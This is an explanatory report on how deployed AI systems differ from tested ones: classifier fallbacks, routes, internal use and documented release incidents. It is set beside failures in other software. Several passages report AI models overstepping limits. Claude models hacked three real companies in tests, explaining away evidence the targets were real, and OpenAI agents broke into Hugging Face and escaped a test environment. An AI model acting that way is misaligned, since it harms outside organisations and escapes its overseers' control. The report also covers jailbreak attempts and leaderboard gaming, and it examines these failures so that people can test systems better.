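| Consumer app | The developer's own system prompt, tools and filters |
| Developer interface (API) | The customer's prompt and tools, with some or all of the developer's filters |
| Trusted access | The same model with certain filters lifted for vetted users |
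| Internal use | Whatever the developer's staff switch on, sometimes without the public filters |

Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted for selected organisations. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers, who would get Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters but not the biology and chemistry ones. A test of how the public Fable 5 handles dangerous biology requests wouldn't apply to the researchers' version, though a test of its cybersecurity filters might.

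Even customers on the same type of route can have different filters. In August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier first in its own apps and developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. The filters may also come to depend on the account. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is factoring in "account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks. The checks on these models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. If Juniper ran on a model with these checks, a customer's past orders could trigger a block that testers with empty accounts would not see.

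### The election-information test

The difference between routes was disputed before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group had put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, gives the October results. Of the answers on how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

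Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had done part of the work through the API. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

If the nonprofit is right, the errors come mainly from the model or from something both routes share, and inactive safeguards account for few of them. But "comparable" could mean several things, and two routes with similar error rates can still get different questions wrong. Sending the same questions through both routes on the same day would settle the dispute.

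Web search is one difference worth checking, because a model without it relies on training data that may predate current election deadlines. When Anthropic tested Claude on over 600 prompts about the midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures don't measure how often the answers were right.

In 2024, Meta and Google told the news organisation Proof News that the consumer versions of their models would better reflect their work on voter information than the developer interfaces (APIs) it had tested. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API's controls later. The companies had a point that API tests may reveal little about consumer apps. However, those tests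 can still be a fair measure of the API, and voters also use products that other firms build on it.

### When a weaker model answers

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5 in the rest.

A benchmark, however, may contain far more flagged questions than ordinary use does. Suppose the classifiers flag a share f of the questions. If the named model gets a share a of the remaining questions right, and the substitute gets a share b of the flagged ones right, the score is

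(1 − f)a + fb

When classifiers flag a question put to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Vals AI's science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% without it, when flagged questions counted as failures. If the same questions were flagged both times, Opus 4.8 accounted for the 37.6-point difference, or about 40% of the correct answers in a score published under Fable 5's name. The classifiers must then have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, many times the share of sessions affected in ordinary use.

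The higher score is for a service that includes the fallback, and the lower one is for a service that refuses instead. Neither score measures what Fable 5's weights can do, which requires a test without the classifiers. Applying either score to ordinary customers also requires knowing how often the classifiers flag their questions.

Safety tests have the same problem. In June, Anthropic reported that its classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. For this test, it ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, whereas users of its apps would have received an answer from Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence that the classifiers blocked access to Fable 5's own abilities on those tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. To learn how far an attacker would get with Opus 4.8's answers, testers would have to run the tasks with the fallback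 to Opus 4.8 turned on.

The system behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. After suspending and restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic used a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's score on a programming test could therefore fall without any change to its weights. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so repeating a June biology test would partly measure a different substitute model.

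*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how API customers can set up fallback to a substitute model, either on Anthropic's servers or in their own software. Testers can make their results much easier to interpret by recording which model answered each question and reporting the score with and without the substitute's answers.

### Internal use without safeguards

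Developers' staff may use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, covers a September briefing by two researchers from the think tank GovAI. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan suggested that this may have contributed to recent incidents but didn't name one.

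OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards. According to Gioino, OpenAI said that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during an internal test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions.

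These statements show that a test can itself cause harm when a model without filters can reach real computers. Results for the public product don't cover that situation, so the developer would need to assess the unfiltered model separately, with the tools and network access that staff give it. The statements concern particular tests, so they don't show how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work. They also don't establish that the public safeguards would have prevented the break-ins.

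### Testing a version that does not refuse

Developers who want to measure dangerous capabilities often test a helpful-only version of the model, turn off the filters, or both, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

A developer who tests the model without its safeguards also learns what it could do if someone later got past them, and so doesn't have to assume that they will always hold. In June, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works on almost any request) of Fable 5's classifiers. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

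The estimate is cautious if the deployed system differs from the tested one only in being more restricted. If a version without refusals fails at a dangerous task despite skilled and persistent attempts, a version with the same abilities and tools, plus refusals and filters, should also fail. This assumes that removing the refusals didn't damage the model's abilities and that the released version hasn't since gained new ones through further training. Measuring how often the released version refuses requires a separate test.

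Adding a tool can invalidate an earlier estimate of a model's abilities. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with software for protein design and bioinformatics but no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins. A test without that software could have missed this ability. Testers also can't safely predict how much a tool will help a model from its effect on an older one. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory stored in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

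Better elicitation, or getting a model to use more of the abilities it already has, can have the same effect. When Gringras used a chain of calls that insistently told Llama 4 to check for misconceptions, its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions rose from 69.0% to 87.7%, with the same weights and no outside information. Opus 4.6 gained only 0.4 points because it had already scored 98.3%. A model that does badly under one set of instructions may therefore do much better under another, though the possible gain varies between models.

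A model that seems unable to do a task may also succeed reliably when given more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who make ten attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no success. If someone later builds a scaffold that makes 500 attempts and automatically recognises a correct solution, the system will succeed more than 99% of the time.

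Gringras says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not when they run the standard safety benchmarks in their model cards. Using scaffolds makes the capability estimates more cautious, but only for the scaffolds testers have thought of. A useful test report lists the tools, the number of attempts and the effort spent on elicitation, so the developer can tell when users have gained something the testers lacked.

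## What do documented machine-learning incidents show?

A harmful change in a real product, unlike a deliberate change in an experiment, can go unnoticed for weeks, and engineers then have to work backwards from complaints or odd statistics to find it. One common cause is training-serving skew, a difference between a model's inputs in training and in production that comes from the pipeline rather than from changes in the world. Machine-learning teams named this problem long before chatbots were popular.

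### One feature, two programs

In an article for the digital bank Nubank, Almeida gives the example of a credit model whose inputs, called features, include the number of transfers a customer made in the last 24 hours. The engineer who writes the production code takes this to mean transfers since midnight.

Suppose a customer makes five transfers between 8 and 11 p.m. and one more at 12:30 a.m., then applies for a loan at 1 a.m. The training code would count six transfers, but the production code counts only the one after midnight. Suppose the model has learned to multiply the odds of default by 1.2 for each transfer, and would put this customer's risk at 10% with the right count. Missing five transfers divides the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so the model's estimate falls to about 4.3%, even though its weights are exactly the ones the data scientists tested. The error also depends on the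 time of day. Just before midnight the two counts almost agree, so an engineer who compares them late in the evening will find nothing wrong.

In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, to include changes in the data over time and feedback loops. To isolate errors in the pipeline, Zinkevich recommends giving the model the same example in training and in production. The results should be identical, and a discrepancy probably means an engineer made a mistake. Language models can't quite meet this standard, because rounding differences between servers change some of their answers.

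Zinkevich's main remedy is to save the features that the production system actually used and train on those. YouTube's home page switched to this method, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. Sharing code between training and production also helps, because two programs that do the same job in different languages tend to start behaving differently over time.

### Missing features at Google Play

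The best-known measurement of the harm skew can do comes from Google's app store, which had over a billion active users. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's platform for building and running machine-learning models, including the one that ranks apps on the store's home page. When engineers compared the production logs with the training data from the same day, they found a few features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. In a randomised experiment on live users, removing the skew raised the app install rate on the home page by 2%.

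The experiment was randomised, so the gain was probably due to the fix. Baylor and colleagues give no margin of error, however, and don't say how long the features had been missing. The store had kept recommending reasonable apps, so there was no obvious failure to report. Zinkevich also mentions a 2% gain in Google Play's install rate but attributes it to refreshing a table that had been out of date for six months, so it may be a separate case. Zinkevich warns that machine-learning systems are prone to such silent failures because they adapt to a broken input and get worse only gradually.

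### Nubank's mismatches

Almeida blames most skew at a model's first release on miscommunication between the data scientists who usually train the model and the engineers who put it into production. Later mismatches mostly come from other teams' services, which supply the features and can change without notice.

Some mismatches are errors in a single value. The training data may record a missing value as blank while the production system records it as zero, or a fraud model may count all of a customer's card purchases when it should count only the settled ones. In other cases, the production system uses the model on a different group of people than it was trained on. A bank might train a model on customers' first loans and then use it to score later loans too. The predictions would be unreliable even if every feature were correct.

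To find mismatches, Nubank records the features behind each live prediction, recomputes them with the training code, and compares the two. It can do this before release by running the new model on live requests without using its predictions. Almeida recommends tracking how often the values differ and by how much, because a feature that is wrong for 10% of customers can do more harm than one that is slightly wrong for 40%. Tiny rounding differences don't count as mismatches. Almeida's examples are illustrative and show which mistakes engineers should look for, but they don't include figures for losses.

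### Claude Code, March and April 2026

An AI assistant's inputs, which include its system prompt, its settings and the earlier conversation, can also go wrong. Early in March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected the related products Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. The API was unaffected, so testing the same models through it would not have revealed these problems.

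On March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from "high" to "medium". At "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had found that "medium" gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company told users about the change in the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company restored the higher one. The tests had correctly detected the loss in intelligence, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it.

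The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, engineers meant to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug caused the software to delete it again at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies its servers had stored to avoid repeating work.

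As in the Google Play fault, an input the model relied on was missing in use. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short test wouldn't include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

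On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

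The 3% figure is limited evidence because Anthropic gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the drop is in percentage points. When a company runs many evaluations, one may well fall by 3% by chance, although a drop in both models makes this less likely. The instruction also arrived with Opus 4.7, so people who tried the new model in Claude Code during its first four days judged the weights and the instruction together. Juniper's 80-word limit could similarly affect customers' opinion of its weights.

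The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Staff were not always using the same software as customers. Zinkevich's guide had warned years earlier that employees are also not typical users.

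Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period. The company also plans to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the relevant code. When engineers retried the review with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is Anthropic's own account, though it includes several details unflattering to the company.

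### Grok, July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being prompted to do so. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

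Like Anthropic, xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and watching what changed. It blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these led the bot to match extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly. The company apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

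Musk had first offered a different explanation, that Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate. Both explanations could be right, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread does more harm in a model that readily goes along with users and might have had little effect on another model. Nobody outside xAI has published a test that separates the two. PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and received no response.

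In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked whether xAI's evaluations before the updates of May 14 and July 4 had shown any warning signs. After the May update, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification". The company promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes to Grok's prompts. According to xAI, a code change reintroduced the July instructions, so a review of prompt edits alone could have missed them.

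### Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025

Accidents changed what Grok's users received, but a company can also deliberately submit one model for evaluation and release another. In its April 2025 launch announcement for the Llama 4 models, which Simon Willison quoted on a blog, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. On this leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Maverick that developers could download was a different model.

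LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. It then ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

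Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But the entry didn't indicate that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. A careful reader could have discovered that the versions differed, but not how far apart they would rank.

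*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in a single month before launching Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish every result, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the public leaderboard was the one available to customers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor that also submits models, but they disclose this and base their analysis on about two million votes.

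Picking the best of many private test results can also inflate the published score, even if the company releases exactly the version that scored best. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Retesting that version would correct this bias and probably give a lower score. This calculation doesn't explain Maverick's fall, because Meta's versions surely weren't all equally good.

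### OpenAI's o3, December 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, tested the early version. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that it scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. When the foundation tested the released o3 on the same private set of puzzles in April 2025, the model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

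ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI confirmed between the early version of o3 and the released one. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products. It used less computing time per question and could take images as input. The early version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released one had not trained on it directly. Because all of these things changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the released model's lower score.

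At the highest effort setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier. At medium effort, seven answers never arrived and counted as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the early version's.

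Scores also fell on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI had claimed more than 25% in December, but the research group Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. This comparison is less clear because the test had changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI contrasting a set of 180 problems with a later set of 290. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and real-world use, and that scores might differ as a result.

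The December results showed what an OpenAI system could do with enough computing power, but they didn't apply to the product later sold under the same name. ARC Prize now calls the early version "o3-preview" and has added a notice to its original article so readers can tell the two apart.

### Simulated tests connected to the internet

The developers of Maverick and o3 knew which version had been tested, but in the 2026 cybersecurity tests during which Claude models hacked three companies, the testers were wrong about the configuration. Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic, asked Claude models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, according to Anthropic's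 *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within two days of starting. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

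The evaluated configuration included internet access, although it was described as having none in Anthropic's records and in the models' instructions. Any score from such a run would have been for a system with internet access that the testers thought had none. The false statement in the prompt may also have influenced the models' behaviour, because it gave them a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

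In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised this view in a September assessment. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they kept going.

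Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must now verify before every cybersecurity evaluation that the environment is sealed. Anthropic also asks them to tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. This change is useful because the instruction still makes sense if someone has misconfigured the environment.

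Developers can be mistaken about the training configuration too. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking, but misconfigured software caused a fraction of training runs to do so anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat.

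### The cases side by side

| Case | What differed | By choice? | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Features present in training were missing in use | No | Google's engineers, by comparing logs with training data | Not published |
| Claude Code, effort | Lower default reasoning effort | Yes | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, reasoning | Software kept deleting earlier reasoning | No | Users | 15 days |
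| Claude Code, brevity | New limits on answer length | Yes | Anthropic, in broader tests after complaints | 4 days |
| Grok | Old instructions returned | No | The public and xAI | 16 hours |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Leaderboard entry was not the released model | Yes | Outsiders, after release | About a week, until LMArena ranked the released model |
| o3 | Released model and computing time differed from the December version | Yes | ARC Prize and Epoch AI | Four months between the first scores and the release |
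| Cybersecurity tests | Environment had internet access | No | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About six months from the first known incident to discovery |

Only the Maverick and o3 cases involved different weights. In the others, the developer could have run every test on the right model and still missed the problem. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on experience with outages, calls most failures in large machine-learning systems "basic, not subtle". These cases fit that description, since a misread setting or a leftover instruction is easy to understand once found.

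How long each failure lasted depended on how visible it was. Grok's posts were public and shocking, so xAI acted within a day. The effort setting made Claude Code somewhat worse for many people, and Anthropic took a month to reverse it. The open internet connection drew no complaints.

### Incidents that nobody published

The table can't show how often configurations differ or how much harm this usually does, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public. Anthropic accounts for half the rows, largely because it published detailed reports. A company that didn't disclose the same failures wouldn't appear, so the number of published incidents is a poor measure of how careful each developer is. Changes that did no harm are missing too, since engineers rarely write reports about them.

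Even a determined search can miss incidents. Anthropic had the full transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, but in its first review it missed a set of runs containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Few companies keep records on that scale, and outsiders can't search those records.

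The published cases probably also underrepresent losses of safety that cause no obvious malfunction. Programmers notice when a coding tool forgets what it was doing, and anyone can retest a downloadable model whose ranking looks too good. But if a compressed model refuses 10% fewer dangerous requests, the users whose requests it now answers have no reason to report it. In Kadadekar's compression experiments, losses were much larger than that in copies that wrote as well as before. The lack of such a case in the table is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

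## What do release failures in other software teach?

AI companies rarely publish full accounts of release failures, and outsiders usually can't check the ones they do publish. Other industries have kept better records. After large trading losses, a rocket explosion and several deaths from radiation therapy, investigators worked out in detail which software had run and who had tested it. American car-safety evaluators have had to decide what to do with a rating when the manufacturer changes the car.

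### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a technician left one of eight servers out of a software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and found that the trouble began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

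In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated it. When the programme opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, which still had the old code, the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after customers had received their shares. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

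Nobody had tested the new flag with the old code, because nobody intended to run them together. A partly installed update is a separate configuration that tests of the complete old and new versions don't cover.

Knight's attempt to undo the update created another untested combination. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning. The old code responded to the flag by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

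Knight had installed the code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. This normally limits the damage from a bad release. But the retail programme didn't open until August 1, so the new code probably received none of the orders it was written for during the early stages. Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

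The SEC says that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have revealed the difference immediately. Test orders would have been less reliable, because an order sent to a random server would have missed the faulty one seven times out of eight, and ten such orders would all have missed it about a quarter of the time. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested this account.

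### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996, because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one as a backup.

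The Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 rockets both carried software that aligned their inertial reference units before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

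The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The backup unit ran the same software on the same flight, so both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, as their specification required after any such error. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from one of them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

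Engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, this was true on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value within the limit. More successful Ariane 4 flights would therefore have provided no evidence about whether the value would stay within the limit on Ariane 5. Similarly, an AI team's count of past uneventful updates is useful only if those updates could have caused the failure in question.

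The tests before launch also missed the fault. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software stand-in for the inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the simulator couldn't supply precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but considered it risky to assume that separate tests and use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5. When investigators later ran the unit's software with data from the flight, the failure occurred again.

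The board recommended testing with as much real equipment as possible and stating every restriction on a component's use. A developer could state such restrictions for a language model by listing the languages, tools, conversation lengths and decoding settings that its tests covered. Juniper's product team would then have seen that the tests did not cover a temperature of 0.8.

### The Therac-25, 1985–1987

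The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Hospitals in the US and Canada had installed only eleven of the machines. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine wasn't set up safely. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it taken from older machines.

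At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons when treating two patients, and quickly corrected it each time. If the operator edited fast enough, the software could apply the correction to only some of the machine's settings. The screen still showed that the beam was ready. One patient, who should have received 180 rads, got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later. The other patient died within three weeks.

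The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when new students used the machine. After the Tyler accidents, he linked these shutdowns to unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had prevented an overdose each time, but the staff had seen the shutdowns as a nuisance. Leveson and Turner report no injuries from the bug on the Therac-20.

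This comparison is good evidence that the missing hardware mattered, though Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on one cause. AECL had also documented its software poorly and told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. Its 1983 safety analysis explicitly left out programming errors.

A component can therefore serve an important purpose that nobody has recorded. In an AI product, this might be a filter that rarely seems to block anything, or an odd sentence in the system prompt whose author has left the company. Before removing it, a team can log when it intervenes and test the system with and without it. Leveson and Turner also recommend recording the reasons for design decisions, so that later engineers don't undo them by accident.

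A safeguard that engineers keep may still depend on the system it is meant to back up. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. An AI model and its filter can also share weaknesses.

### Tesla's removal of radar, 2021

In spring 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America and relied on cameras to detect obstacles. Three US evaluators withdrew ratings before anyone had shown that the new cars were less safe. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), removed its check marks for four safety features from cars built on or after April 27, Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA explained that it had "no test results for Tesla's recent changes", according to ABC 17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings*.

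The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) withdrew its top award from the Model 3 without radar but kept it for cars with radar (Krisher, *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, 2021). The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports required some of the features NHTSA no longer listed, and it dropped the Model 3 as a "Top Pick".

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told Electrek (2021) that the features were active in all new cars. He also said that NHTSA automatically removes its marks for new hardware until it retests the car, which agrees with NHTSA's explanation. A missing mark meant that the agency had no evidence about the new version, not that the version was dangerous.

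IIHS then tested a Model 3 without radar and, according to Consumer Reports, gave it the same ratings as the earlier car. NECN reported that both organisations restored their awards. IIHS (2021) announced that the newer cars' pedestrian rating rose from "advanced" to "superior" after a software update. IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* lists results separately by build date.

| Pedestrian test | Built before May 2021 | Built after April 2021 |
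|---|---|---|
| Child crossing, car at 12 mph | Slowed by 3 mph before impact | Avoided |
| Child crossing, car at 25 mph | Slowed by 5 mph before impact | Avoided |
| Adult crossing, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult walking along the road, 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult walking along the road, 37 mph | Slowed by 34 mph before impact | Avoided |

The table shows that an evaluator can limit a rating to a tested version and publish two ratings under one product name. It doesn't show that cameras are better than radar, because the sensors and software both changed. NHTSA still distinguishes between versions of a model. The first car to meet its new benchmark for driver assistance was the "later-release" 2026 Model Y, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA’s eight-point ADAS test*.

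A car's build date identifies its hardware but not necessarily its software. Tesla's *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021) mentions that the company adds safety features through over-the-air updates, so a car's software can change after the car is tested.

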